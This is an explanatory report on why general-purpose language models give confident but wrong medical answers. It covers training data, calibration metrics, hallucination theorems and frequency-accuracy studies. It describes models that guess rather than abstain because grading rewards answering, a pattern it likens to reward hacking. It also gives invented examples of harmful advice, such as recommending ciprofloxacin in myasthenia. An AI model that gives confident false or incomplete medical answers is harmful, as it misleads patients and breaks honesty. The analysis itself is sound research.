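# Why general-purpose language models make confident clinical errors without condition-specific training

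## What a general-purpose model is and what counts as a confident clinical error

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train a general-purpose model on broad text and offer it for any task, without training aimed at one disease or specialty. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general-purpose models. Patients ask them about symptoms, medicines and test results, and clinicians consult them too. Their answers are fluent, but some are wrong or leave out something important, with no change of tone to warn the reader.

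Researchers dispute the popular explanation that a general-purpose model makes confident clinical errors because it was never trained on the specific condition and so never properly learned about it. They also dispute whether further training on material about the disease would fix these errors. Testing both claims requires some idea of how much medical text the model has already been trained on, and a stricter definition of "confident error", a phrase that covers several different failures.

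### How medical text gets into a model

Developers train a model in stages, the longest of which is pretraining. The model receives passages from a very large corpus and predicts each next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to make the token that came next a little more probable. Nothing in this procedure marks a passage as true or false, so a current treatment guideline and a mistaken forum post train the model in the same way.

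Commercial developers publish little about their training data. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025), a paper on outdated medical knowledge in language models, collects what they have disclosed. The disclosed sources for OpenAI's GPT-4o include public web pages and proprietary data from partnerships, such as paywalled content and archives. The paper reports finding no specifics for a 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral.

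Olmo 3, a family of fairly small models, gives a much clearer view of training data because the Allen Institute for AI has released its complete recipe. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports a pretraining mix of 5.9 trillion tokens, of which 76.1% come from web pages and 13.6% from academic PDFs. Most of the rest is computer code and mathematics, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together contribute 0.04%. Medicine is not listed as a separate category, so the medical text is in the web pages and PDFs.

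In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a cleaned web corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 topics, and health made up 6.5%. At that share, the 4.5 trillion web tokens in the Olmo 3 mix would include close to 300 billion tokens about health. This estimate is rough because the Olmo team changed the balance of topics and the health label also covers wellness, nutrition and veterinary science. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) describes a recipe for medical training data whose filter for medical content similarly cut each of three large web collections to under 10% of its original size. The paper notes that commercial pages dilute the medical material.

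A general-purpose model is trained on plenty of medical text overall. Any gaps would be in text about particular conditions or in particular kinds of text.

The filters that developers apply to web pages affect which health text a model is trained on, and how much. The Olmo team scored pages with a classifier whose examples of good text came from chatbot conversations and from a forum where people explain things in simple terms. A page that resembles those examples can score high even if its medical content is wrong. In the corpus that Wettig and colleagues sorted, a filter for educational value raised the health share from 6.5% to 14.3%, while one that favours text resembling chatbot conversations raised it only to 7.6%.

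The Olmo team's crawler did not bypass paywalls when collecting PDFs, so it could collect articles from subscription journals only where free copies existed. The team also removed documents that tie medical details to a named person, unless they were of a type meant for publication. This sound privacy rule also means that the training data mostly describes disease as authors present it to an audience, and includes little of what doctors write in patients' notes.

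*MedLLM* (2026), which presents a small open medical model, notes that PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, offers plenty of text, but mostly in the style of scientific abstracts, with too little of the explanatory writing that health questions call for. In the large scientific collection described in *Data Darwinism Part I* (2026), medicine accounts for about 39% of the tokens in research papers but 11% of those in books. A condition may therefore be well covered in trial reports but thinly covered in text that tells a patient when to go to hospital.

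After pretraining the model, the Olmo team ran a shorter stage called midtraining on 100 billion tokens, chosen mainly to improve the model's mathematics, coding and question answering. None of the sources they list for this stage is specifically medical.

Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example conversations. In preference tuning, it receives pairs of answers, one better and one worse, and training makes the better one more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a grader or an automatic check scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses most of the Olmo 3 procedure, used 2.1 million examples for supervised fine-tuning and 150,000 pairs for preference tuning. About 300,000 of the examples come from WildChat,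 a collection of real conversations with chatbots, so they can include medical questions that users happened to ask. For reinforcement learning, Ettinger and colleagues used mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat. This kind of grading can also reward guessing, as discussed in the next section.

### Fine-tuning and retrieval

Anyone with access to a model's weights can train it further. Fine-tuning means further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, and medical adaptation means further pretraining or fine-tuning on medical text in general. *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of medical language models, describes adapting a model by continuing its pretraining on biomedical text or by fine-tuning it on instructions and answers that medical experts have selected. Some developers instead train a model from scratch on biomedical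 text, so it is never general-purpose.

"Medical data" can mean different things in such projects, but patient records are scarce even where the developer set out to build a medical model. *Facts Fade Fast* describes two adapted models, PMC-LLaMA and BioMistral, that had further pretraining on PubMed abstracts and full papers. The corpus behind *MedXIAOHE* (2026), a medical model that handles images and text, contains about 640 billion tokens, including 310 billion from the public web and 280 billion from licensed medical books and papers. The training data for *BioClinical ModernBERT* (2025), a model that analyses text but doesn't generate it, contains 50.7 billion tokens of biomedical literature and 2.8 billion of clinical text.

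Condition-specific training is narrower still and means fine-tuning on material about one disease or a small group of diseases. *Continued Pretraining of FinBERT on Finnish Histopathological Reports* (2026) takes a general Finnish model, trained on news, online discussions and web pages with only incidental medical content, and trains it further on reports of tissue examined under a microscope. This is close to condition-specific training but doesn't meet the definition, because the reports are a single type of document that covers many diseases.

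Retrieval gives a model extra information without changing its weights. When a question arrives, a search system fetches documents, such as a guideline or a drug label, and supplies them to the model with the question. The documents are supplied only for that question, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights and so affects every later answer, including answers on other subjects. When a guideline is revised, a hospital that uses retrieval can replace a file instead of training the model again, as fine-tuning would require. However, the search can return the wrong document, and the model can fail to use the right one.

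The distinction matters for the argument about missing data because, if a model errs for lack of a fact, either method could in principle supply it. Showing that a model lacked information therefore does not show that it needed fine-tuning.

### Four ways for an answer to be wrong

*A Survey on LLM-Assisted Clinical Trial Recruitment* (2025) found no accepted taxonomy of errors, and found that overlapping labels such as "incorrect reasoning" and "lack of knowledge" were used as if they were independent. Four faults are worth distinguishing here. The examples all concern one invented patient, a woman with myasthenia gravis, an uncommon autoimmune disease that weakens the muscles.

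The first invented example contains a false statement. She asks which antibiotics are safe for her, and the answer includes ciprofloxacin, described as carrying no particular risk in her disease. Antibiotics of that class can worsen the weakness, and their labels carry a warning against giving them to patients like her. Most people use "hallucination" to mean this kind of error, a plausible statement that is false or unsupported.

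A confident error can be an omission. She asks how to take pyridostigmine, a standard medicine for the disease. Every sentence in the invented answer is accurate, including those about timing and stomach cramps, but the answer never mentions that trouble breathing or swallowing is an emergency.

**A wrong judgement from correct facts.** In a hypothetical example, a woman with myasthenia writes that since yesterday she has been breathless when lying down and cannot cough properly. The model correctly explains that myasthenia can affect the breathing muscles and that infections can set off a crisis, then advises her to raise it at her routine appointment in two weeks. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) uses medical terms for failures of this type, such as premature closure (settling on a diagnosis too early) and anchoring (sticking to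 a first impression), and counts invented information separately.

**Acceptance of a false premise.** In this invented example, the patient writes that her antibody test was negative, so she does not have myasthenia, and asks how quickly she can stop her tablets. The model's answer builds on her mistake and gives a schedule for stopping. A negative test does not rule out myasthenia, because some people with the disease have no detectable antibodies.

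A grader who looks only for false sentences will catch the ciprofloxacin answer but may pass the other three. Some grading schemes define error more broadly. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a paper on expert labelling of medical answers, counts a passage as erroneous if it is factually wrong or conveys the wrong certainty, risk or urgency, and it puts missing information in a separate category. Because schemes differ in what they count, error rates are hard to compare across studies.

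Any of the four can be a *confident error*, which here means a wrong or dangerously incomplete answer given without a matching sign of doubt. An answer that got the antibiotic wrong but urged her to check with a pharmacist, because the model's information on her disease might be unreliable, would be an error but not a confident one.

### Measuring confidence

A written answer expresses doubt partly through its wording, which is hard to score, so researchers mostly measure confidence with numbers. They can ask the model for a percentage or read the probabilities it computes. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), for example, uses the highest probability that the model assigns to any of the listed answer options. Patients don't see either number unless someone chooses to display it.

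Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. In a well-calibrated model, predicted probabilities match how often the answers turn out correct (*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, 2026), so about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence should be right.

The usual measure of a mismatch is expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts answers into confidence bands, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy within each band, and averages the gaps, with each band counting in proportion to the number of answers in it:

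$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $M$ is the number of bands, $|B_m|$ the number of answers in band $m$, and $n$ the total number of answers. Suppose a model gives only 100 answers, all at 90% confidence, and 70 are right. The gap is 20 percentage points and the ECE is 0.20. If the model also gives 300 answers at 60% confidence and 180 are right, that band has no gap, and the ECE for the whole set drops to 0.05, although the first 100 answers are as overconfident as before.

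So a model can have a low ECE and still be poorly calibrated on questions about an uncommon disease. These questions are few, and they share confidence bands with questions about common diseases. Within a band, underconfidence on some questions can cancel overconfidence on others.

The formula also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* therefore adds mean confidence minus mean accuracy, which is positive when the model is overconfident. It also reports the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any single band.

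The choice of bands also affects ECE, as *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) points out. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) uses 15 bands, while *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) uses ten, plus an eleventh for answers given with exactly 100% confidence. Because papers use different bands, small differences in ECE between them mean little.

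More seriously, good calibration may not help anyone spot the wrong answers. A model that is right 95% of the time and attaches 95% confidence to every answer has an ECE of zero, but its confidence gives no information about which answers to distrust. To measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, researchers commonly use AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect separation.

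All these measures require each answer to be marked right or wrong. This is easy with multiple-choice questions, but with the pyridostigmine answer, someone has to decide whether leaving out the warning makes it wrong.

### Three claims in one

The title of this report runs together three claims that evidence can test separately.

1. *Missing data causes the errors.* If this is right, accuracy should fall as the amount of text about a condition falls, and adding text should raise it. The first pattern alone would be weak evidence, because rare diseases are often hard for physicians too.
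2. *Confidence does not fall when knowledge is missing.* General overconfidence would not establish this. A model could be ten points too sure of everything and still be much less sure about myasthenia than about asthma, which would at least give its users a usable signal. The test is whether confidence moves when knowledge runs out.
3. *Condition-specific training would remove the errors.* The fair test takes one starting model, trains one copy on the condition, and puts the same questions to both, preferably with retrieval as a third arm. What such comparisons have found belongs to the section on medical and condition-specific training. "Remove" is also a much stronger word than "reduce".

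Any one of these can be true while another is false. Missing training text could cause many false statements but explain few of the wrong judgements, because in those cases the answer already contained the facts. Successful fine-tuning would not prove that data had been missing either. A model fine-tuned on myasthenia guidelines might begin to include the breathing warning because it had learned the fact, or because it had learned to end each answer with a list of danger signs. One way to tell is to ask the original model directly whether breathlessness in myasthenia is an emergency. If it reliably answers yes, it had learned the fact before fine-tuning.

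## Why training produces plausible false statements

Errors in the training text are only one source of errors in a model's answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a pretrained model should be expected to produce false statements even if its training text contains none. It then argues that many of these errors survive post-training because the usual tests reward guessing over answering "I don't know". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) revises the argument for *Nature* and adds experiments. Most of the authors did this work at OpenAI, which sells such models.

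The claim about pretraining is a theorem, so whether it applies to medicine depends on whether its assumptions hold there. The claim about post-training is about incentives, and supporting it requires evidence of how developers train and choose their models.

### From writing answers to judging them

Kalai and colleagues begin with a task easier than writing, a yes-or-no test they call Is-It-Valid. They divide all the plausible texts a model might produce into valid texts, $V$, and errors, $E$. Half the test items are valid texts, sampled as often as they occur in the training text, and the other half are drawn at random from $E$. The task is to label each item valid or erroneous, and tossing a coin would get half of them wrong.

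Any language model can do this task, because it assigns a probability to every text. The rule is to label a text valid if its probability is above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors, and erroneous otherwise. The theorem links the share of items the model mislabels, $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$, to the share of its own writing that is erroneous, $\mathrm{err}$:

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

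The factor of two arises because an erroneous text that the model rates above the threshold makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above $1/|E|$, which is more than twice as much.

The valid texts that the model rates below the threshold make up half as large a share of the test as they do of real writing. A calibrated model gives its low-rated texts, taken together, about the same total probability as they have in real writing. Each low-rated text gets at most $1/|E|$, so the valid ones together get at most $|V|/|E|$, and the rest of the total must go to errors.

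The correction $|V|/|E|$ is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and only two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". The other correction, $\delta$, measures miscalibration in a narrower sense than the one defined earlier. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and the share of real writing those texts make up. If this gap were large, the model could predict text better by scaling the probabilities of all those texts up or down together. Pretraining should already make such an easy improvement, so Kalai and colleagues expect $\delta$ to be small in a pretrained model.

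The link is useful because researchers already understand what makes classification hard. Correct spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, so models rarely misspell. Some models are badly suited to a task. In May 2025, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, partly because it processes tokens instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled out the word and counted one. Birthdays are hard because no pattern connects a person to a date, so a model cannot work out a birthday that was missing from its training text.

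### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2024) had already proved a bound for such arbitrary facts in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Kalai and colleagues extended it to cover questions and "I don't know" answers. Both versions use Alan Turing's estimate of the *missing mass*, the probability that the next item from a source will be one that has not appeared before. I. J. Good published the estimate in 1953.

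Turing's estimate is the share of items in the sample that occur exactly once. Imagine a pile of statements, each giving one drug and its dose. Pull one out at random and look for the same drug in the rest of the pile. The search fails only if that statement was the sole mention, so the share of sole mentions indicates how often a fresh statement would concern a new drug. Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate:

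$$\mathrm{sr} = \frac{|S|}{N}$$

Here $S$ is the set of questions that the training data answers exactly once, and $N$ is the number of training examples.

The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, turns on a simple observation. A model has no information about the dose of a drug it never met in training, so the right dose might as well come from a lottery held after training ends. Every plausible dose is then equally likely to be right, and on average the model mislabels half of the Is-It-Valid items about unseen drugs. Doubling that half gives the whole missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates. With probability of at least 99%,

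$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $\min_c |E_c|$ is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question.

The theorem predicts errors about facts that never appeared in the training data. It allows a model to memorise every fact that did appear, even once. The once-mentioned facts serve only to estimate how many facts never appeared. The prediction has some experimental support. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites simulations by Miao and Kearns in which changing the novelty of the training set changed the hallucination rate as Kalai and Vempala predicted.

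### A worked example with drug doses

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a corpus contains 1,000 statements of drug doses, that 200 of them name a drug that appears nowhere else, and that no rule connects a drug to its dose. The share of statements about drugs that appear only once, called the singleton rate, is 20%. A calibrated pretrained model should then get at least about 20% of dose questions wrong, if each drug makes up the same share of the questions as of the statements.

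The singleton rate is the number of drugs mentioned exactly once divided by the total number of statements, not by the number of drugs. If the corpus covered 1,000 drugs, with 200 mentioned once and 800 mentioned ten times each, it would contain 8,200 statements, and the singleton rate would be 200/8,200, or about 2.4%.

The theorem subtracts corrections from the share of sole mentions to get the minimum error rate. With $N$ = 1,000, the correction containing $\sqrt{N}$ is 2.4, which is larger than any possible error rate, so the theorem guarantees no minimum for a corpus that small. This correction falls to 0.12 at a million statements and 0.015 at 100 million. Suppose a corpus has 100 million statements, 20 million of them sole mentions, and every question has at least 200 plausible wrong answers. The guaranteed minimum for a perfectly calibrated model is then 0.20 − 0.01 − 0.015, or 17.5%.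 The 0.01 depends on the number of plausible wrong answers, and if some drugs had only 19 plausible wrong doses, it would be larger and the minimum would fall to 8%.

For a yes-or-no question, such as whether an antibiotic is safe in myasthenia, this formula again gives no useful lower bound on the error rate, because there is only one wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound for multiple-choice questions that don't allow abstaining. With two options, the error rate is at least the misclassification rate of the best Is-It-Valid classifier that can be built from the given type of model.

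### Why post-training leaves the guesses in place

These theorems describe the model at the end of pretraining. Developers can then train it to say "I don't know" about drugs that were not in its training data, and to some extent they do. Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to how models are graded.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, such as "I don't know." If a model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right, giving it earns 0.3 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Answering scores higher on average whenever the chance of being right is above zero. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets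 3 or 4, and a fair reply with some factual errors gets 5 or 6, so even there an abstention may score lower than a partly false answer.

Reinforcement learning creates the same incentive to guess whenever its grader rewards only correct answers. So does medical adaptation if the developer tunes the model to raise its score on an exam that doesn't penalize wrong answers.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in April 2026, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and gave no answer to the rest. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it made more than three times as many errors.

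A penalty for wrong answers changes the ranking. If each error costs one point, GPT-5-mini scores about −5 per 100 questions and o4-mini about −56. Kalai and colleagues propose tying the penalty to a confidence threshold $t$, above which the test-taker should answer. A right answer earns 1, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. A model whose answer has probability $c$ of being right can expect

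$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when $c$ is greater than $t$.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 ($t$ = 0.5) | Penalty 3 ($t$ = 0.75) | Penalty 9 ($t$ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Some human exams already penalize wrong answers, including NEET, India's entrance exam for medical schools. The exam instructions state the penalty, and Kalai and colleagues want benchmark questions to state it too. Otherwise a model can't adjust to the penalty, and developers would have to agree on a single right level of caution.

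In a February 2026 experiment, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered every SimpleQA question twice, judged whether the two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. When the questions didn't mention scoring, this check reduced wrong answers but also lowered accuracy in all four models, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 36% for Grok 4. When the questions stated the scoring, the check improved every model's score at every penalty tested for wrong answers. Scores improved even with no penalty, where the instructions asked for a best guess and the models used the check to pick the better of their two answers.

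This experiment shows that an accuracy score can make a useful safeguard look as if it worsens performance, but not that accuracy scores caused these models to guess. Vempala describes the 2025 paper as "entirely theoretical" in a talk on it, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both a model's inability to recall a fact and its incentive not to abstain as contributors, but do not separate them experimentally. The 2026 paper compares questions about obscure things that exist with questions that have no answer. A model is about equally unable to recall an answer in both cases, but the honest response differs, so a difference in behaviour is harder to attribute to missing knowledge.

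The 2026 version acknowledges a practical weakness in the remedy, which is that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A patient with myasthenia who asks about antibiotics will not specify a nine-point penalty for a wrong answer. A single penalty also doesn't suit every mistake, since the wrong antibiotic could put her in intensive care, while a mistake about a tablet's colour would only confuse her.

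### How well the assumptions fit medicine

The singleton bound applies only to facts that no rule can supply. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors about systematic facts, which follow from rules, such as the results of arithmetic. Much of medicine falls between the two. The dose of a new drug is close to arbitrary, but the warning about ciprofloxacin in myasthenia is less so because it covers a whole class of antibiotics with similar names. A model that has learned the warning for the class can apply it to a drug in that class that its training text hardly mentions.

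Many medical facts that look arbitrary are repeated widely. The standard dose of a common drug appears in its label, in formularies and in guidelines, so its singleton rate should be near zero. References to scientific articles are also repeated widely, on web pages, in CVs and in indexes, yet models have been notorious for inventing them. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store everything in their training data. Kalai and colleagues similarly observe that a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles built from the same training data. An invented dose for a common drug would need a similar explanation, and more text about the drug might not help. So even in the theory that gives missing data its clearest role, missing data does not explain every false statement.

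The theorem also assumes that questions arrive in the same proportions as in the training text. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic and say that error rates may be even higher when the assumption doesn't hold. That seems right for a helpline for one rare disease, where most questions would concern facts the training text barely covers. But the error rate could well be lower for a service that mainly handles colds and back pain.

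The bounds explain other kinds of confident error less well. The general bound allows any choice of $E$, so an answer about pyridostigmine that omits the breathing warning could count as an error. But the proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, and accurate web pages about the drug can omit that warning, which would make them errors too. A model that imitates such pages will also omit the warning, and explaining this doesn't require a theorem about missing facts. The singleton bound also doesn't cover the answer that got the woman with worsening breathlessness a routine appointment, because that answer stated the relevant facts correctly.

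### Whether such errors are inevitable

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only in pretrained models, not in all language models, as several writers have claimed. A program could answer a fixed list of questions, use a calculator for arithmetic, and say "I don't know" to everything else, without ever stating a falsehood. The theorem allows this program because it is badly calibrated, as measured by $\delta$. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions are unanswerable, but that a model can abstain from answering them.

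Retrieval would let a model answer more questions, but it would not remove the incentive to guess, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing whenever the search finds nothing useful.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether giving up calibration is enough to avoid errors, and proved that in Kalai and Vempala's setting it isn't. They define a model's innovation rate, $g(U)$, as the total probability it gives to statements absent from its training data. If $g(H)$ is the total probability it gives to false statements, then with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$

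$$g(H) \;\ge\; g(U)\left(1 - \frac{K}{\varepsilon\,|U|}\right)$$

where $K$ is the largest possible number of true statements and $|U|$ the number of statements absent from the training data. Suppose there are 10,000 absent statements for every true one, and set $\varepsilon$ at 0.01. Then, with 99% probability, at least 99% of what the model adds to its training text is false. The fixed-list program survives this theorem because it adds nothing.

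Under the same assumptions, Kalai and Vempala's bound weakens as the corpus grows, which left open the possibility that enough text would eliminate hallucination. They needed a further assumption to rule this out, but Das and Srivastava rule it out without one. However, when Das and Srivastava express their bound through missing mass, they have to divide by $K+1$, which makes the guarantee very weak. With a million true statements and a missing mass of 20%, it guarantees an error rate of at least about 0.00002%.

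The theorem also assumes that every absent statement is equally likely to be true. This is the arbitrary-fact assumption again, and it fails when a model correctly extends a drug-class warning to an antibiotic absent from its training data. Das and Srivastava tested their idea on simple models that predict each word from the previous one to six words, using 2,350 customer reviews as training text. The share of new sentences closely tracked the share that judges rejected. But the judges decided only whether a sentence could be a review, which is a very different judgment from whether a dose is right. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on a model's output may reduce hallucination without stopping the model from producing anything new.

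*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies a more abstract game. An opponent picks a "language", meaning an infinite set of strings, from a known collection and reveals its strings one at a time. An algorithm must keep producing new strings from the same language. Earlier work had shown that, for any countable collection, some algorithm makes only finitely many errors. The paper instead allows errors to continue for ever at a limited rate. It proves that for every rate above zero, there is a collection for which that rate is the lowest any algorithm can achieve. These collections are uncountable, so the theorem does not give an error rate for a real chatbot. It is evidence against a single natural hallucination rate, since the lowest achievable rate depends on what the algorithm has to learn.

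### What the theory implies about confidence

The pretraining argument implies that a calibrated model's wording may not show the uncertainty in its probabilities, although none of these theorems deals directly with tone. If a drug never appeared in training and has 20 plausible doses, the calibrated model that Kalai and colleagues construct in their proof gives each dose the same probability, which is 5% if the model never abstains. It then writes one of them in the same plain sentence it would use for a dose with a probability of 99%.

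Asking the same question more than once can expose a false answer. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three wrong dates, 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, without any sign of doubt. The agreement check in the 2026 experiment relies on the same kind of inconsistency, but a patient who asks only once won't see it.

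So a calibrated pretrained model's confidence, measured by the probabilities it assigns to answers, should fall when it lacks an arbitrary fact. Post-training can weaken that signal. In OpenAI's 2023 results for GPT-4 (reprinted in Kalai and Vempala, 2024, and Kalai et al., 2025), the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards. Only measurement can show how much of the signal remains when newer models answer medical questions.

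## How accuracy depends on what was written about a condition

If models err because too little was written about a condition, their accuracy should rise with the number of documents that contain the relevant fact. Testing this requires access to a model's training text, so researchers have mostly used small, older models. The most detailed medical study of this kind is about the meaning of doctors' shorthand.

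### Counting documents for trivia questions

The finding that models are more accurate on facts that appear more often in their training text goes back to research on general trivia. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023, first circulated in 2022) used software to tag the people, places and things named in 2.1 terabytes of text. They treated a document as relevant to a question if it mentioned both the question's subject and its answer. To count documents relevant to where Dante was born, for example, they counted those that mention both Dante and Florence. The method is rough, because when the team read 300 of the selected documents, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

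Accuracy rose steeply with the number of relevant documents. BLOOM-176B, an open model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters (weights), answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten relevant documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000, though it still got a large minority wrong.

Counting only the documents that mention the subject worked less well, and this count did not predict accuracy among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents. There may be many pages about myasthenia gravis but few that mention it alongside a particular antibiotic, so the total amount written about a condition can be a poor guide to whether a model has learned a given fact about it.

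Kandpal and colleagues discarded questions with no relevant documents, since a count of zero probably meant a tagging error. Their results therefore provide little evidence about facts absent from the training text, which are the ones the singleton bound covers.

To test whether questions about obscure things are simply harder, researchers had people answer the same kind of question with the relevant text in front of them. These people did best on the questions with the fewest documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. The rare questions were not harder to understand, though this doesn't show how hard they are to answer from memory.

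To test whether the correlation was causal, the team also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a corpus of web pages. They then took 100 questions from each band of document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained a second model on what was left. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, and both did badly on questions that had few. The deletions removed about 30% of the corpus, so the second model also had less training overall, but this made it only slightly worse in general. None of the medical studies described below deleted text and retrained a model, so the direct evidence that removing text causes errors comes from trivia questions.

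Kandpal and colleagues doubted that collecting more web pages would help much. The five corpora they studied were collected in different efforts, yet the same facts were common or rare in all of them, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. Accuracy on rare facts rose only slowly with model size. Extending the trend for BLOOM suggested that matching people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents would take more than $10^{18}$ parameters, over five million times as many as BLOOM-176B has. Retrieval helped far more than increasing model size. Giving models the right Wikipedia paragraph raised accuracy most on questions about rare facts, and an ordinary keyword search raised it however many relevant documents a question had.

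### Shorthand in hospital notes

*Diagnosing our datasets* (Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, May 2025) applied this approach to medicine. Doctors' shorthand suits the approach because each item has a short meaning that a grader can check. Real hospital notes are also full of shorthand, and general-purpose models are seldom trained on such text.

Counting shorthand is harder than counting names. A search for documents that contain both "CA" and "cancer" also finds pages about cancer in California. Jia and colleagues therefore took a sample of up to 500 documents containing both the shorthand and its meaning, and had GPT-4o judge how many used the shorthand in the medical sense. They multiplied the total by that share:

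$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_{\text{relevant}}}{n} \times N_{\text{both}}$$

If 10,000 documents contained both terms and 200 of 500 sampled documents used the shorthand correctly, the estimate would be 4,000. Some documents use "fx" for "fracture" without spelling it out, so the team made a similar estimate from documents that contain the shorthand alone. For one of their two tests, they used the larger estimate.

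The MedLingo test has 100 questions based on discharge notes from one hospital, and the questions give very little context. CASI, an existing set, has 5,887 snippets of notes covering 59 abbreviations with a total of 147 meanings. CASI is easier to answer without knowing the abbreviations, because a snippet sometimes gives the full term first.

On CASI, the counts had Spearman correlations with accuracy of 0.56 to 0.72, depending on the model and the corpus. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings, so 1 would mean that the meanings ranked in the same order by count and by accuracy, and 0 would mean no relationship. Raw counts, without the GPT-4o check, had weaker correlations of 0.44 to 0.66. The models were LLaMA 7B, Alpaca 7B, OLMo Instruct 7B and Flan-T5 11B, which are all small and have long since been replaced.

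LLaMA 7B's accuracy correlated more strongly with term counts from Dolma, a corpus it was not trained on (0.64), than with counts from RedPajama, which Jia and colleagues list as its training corpus (0.56). The RedPajama counts were less exact because its search index went offline during the study. But a simpler explanation also fits the result: all these counts measure how widely people use a term. A widely used term may be easier for a model for several reasons, and the correlation does not show which documents, if any, taught the model what the term means.

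Larger models were also more accurate when trained on the same text. "AMA", meaning "advanced maternal age", appeared in an estimated 844 documents. LLaMA 7B and 13B never got it right, while LLaMA 33B did 77% of the time and LLaMA 65B did 94% of the time. Even for "DC" meaning "discharge", with an estimated count above 29,000, accuracy rose from 31% in the smallest model to 72% in the largest. Jia and colleagues conclude that the amount of text was not the limiting factor for most of this shorthand.

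Newer models also did better at a given size. Llama 3.1 8B scored 64% on CASI, the same as LLaMA 65B, with about an eighth of the parameters. On MedLingo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) scored 96%, compared with 71% for LLaMA 65B. Neither newer model's training corpus is public, so outsiders can't tell whether the improvement came from more text or better training.

Even so, how often a term appears in Dolma poorly reflects how often it appears in hospital notes. Across the 100 MedLingo terms, the correlation between the two counts was only 0.15, too weak to distinguish from chance in a sample of that size.

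| Shorthand | Meaning | Uses in hospital notes | Estimated documents in Dolma |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMM | moist mucous membranes | 168,801 | 1 |
| NC | normocephalic (normal head size and shape) | 114,379 | 50 |
| AVSS | afebrile, vital signs stable | 10,766 | 12 |
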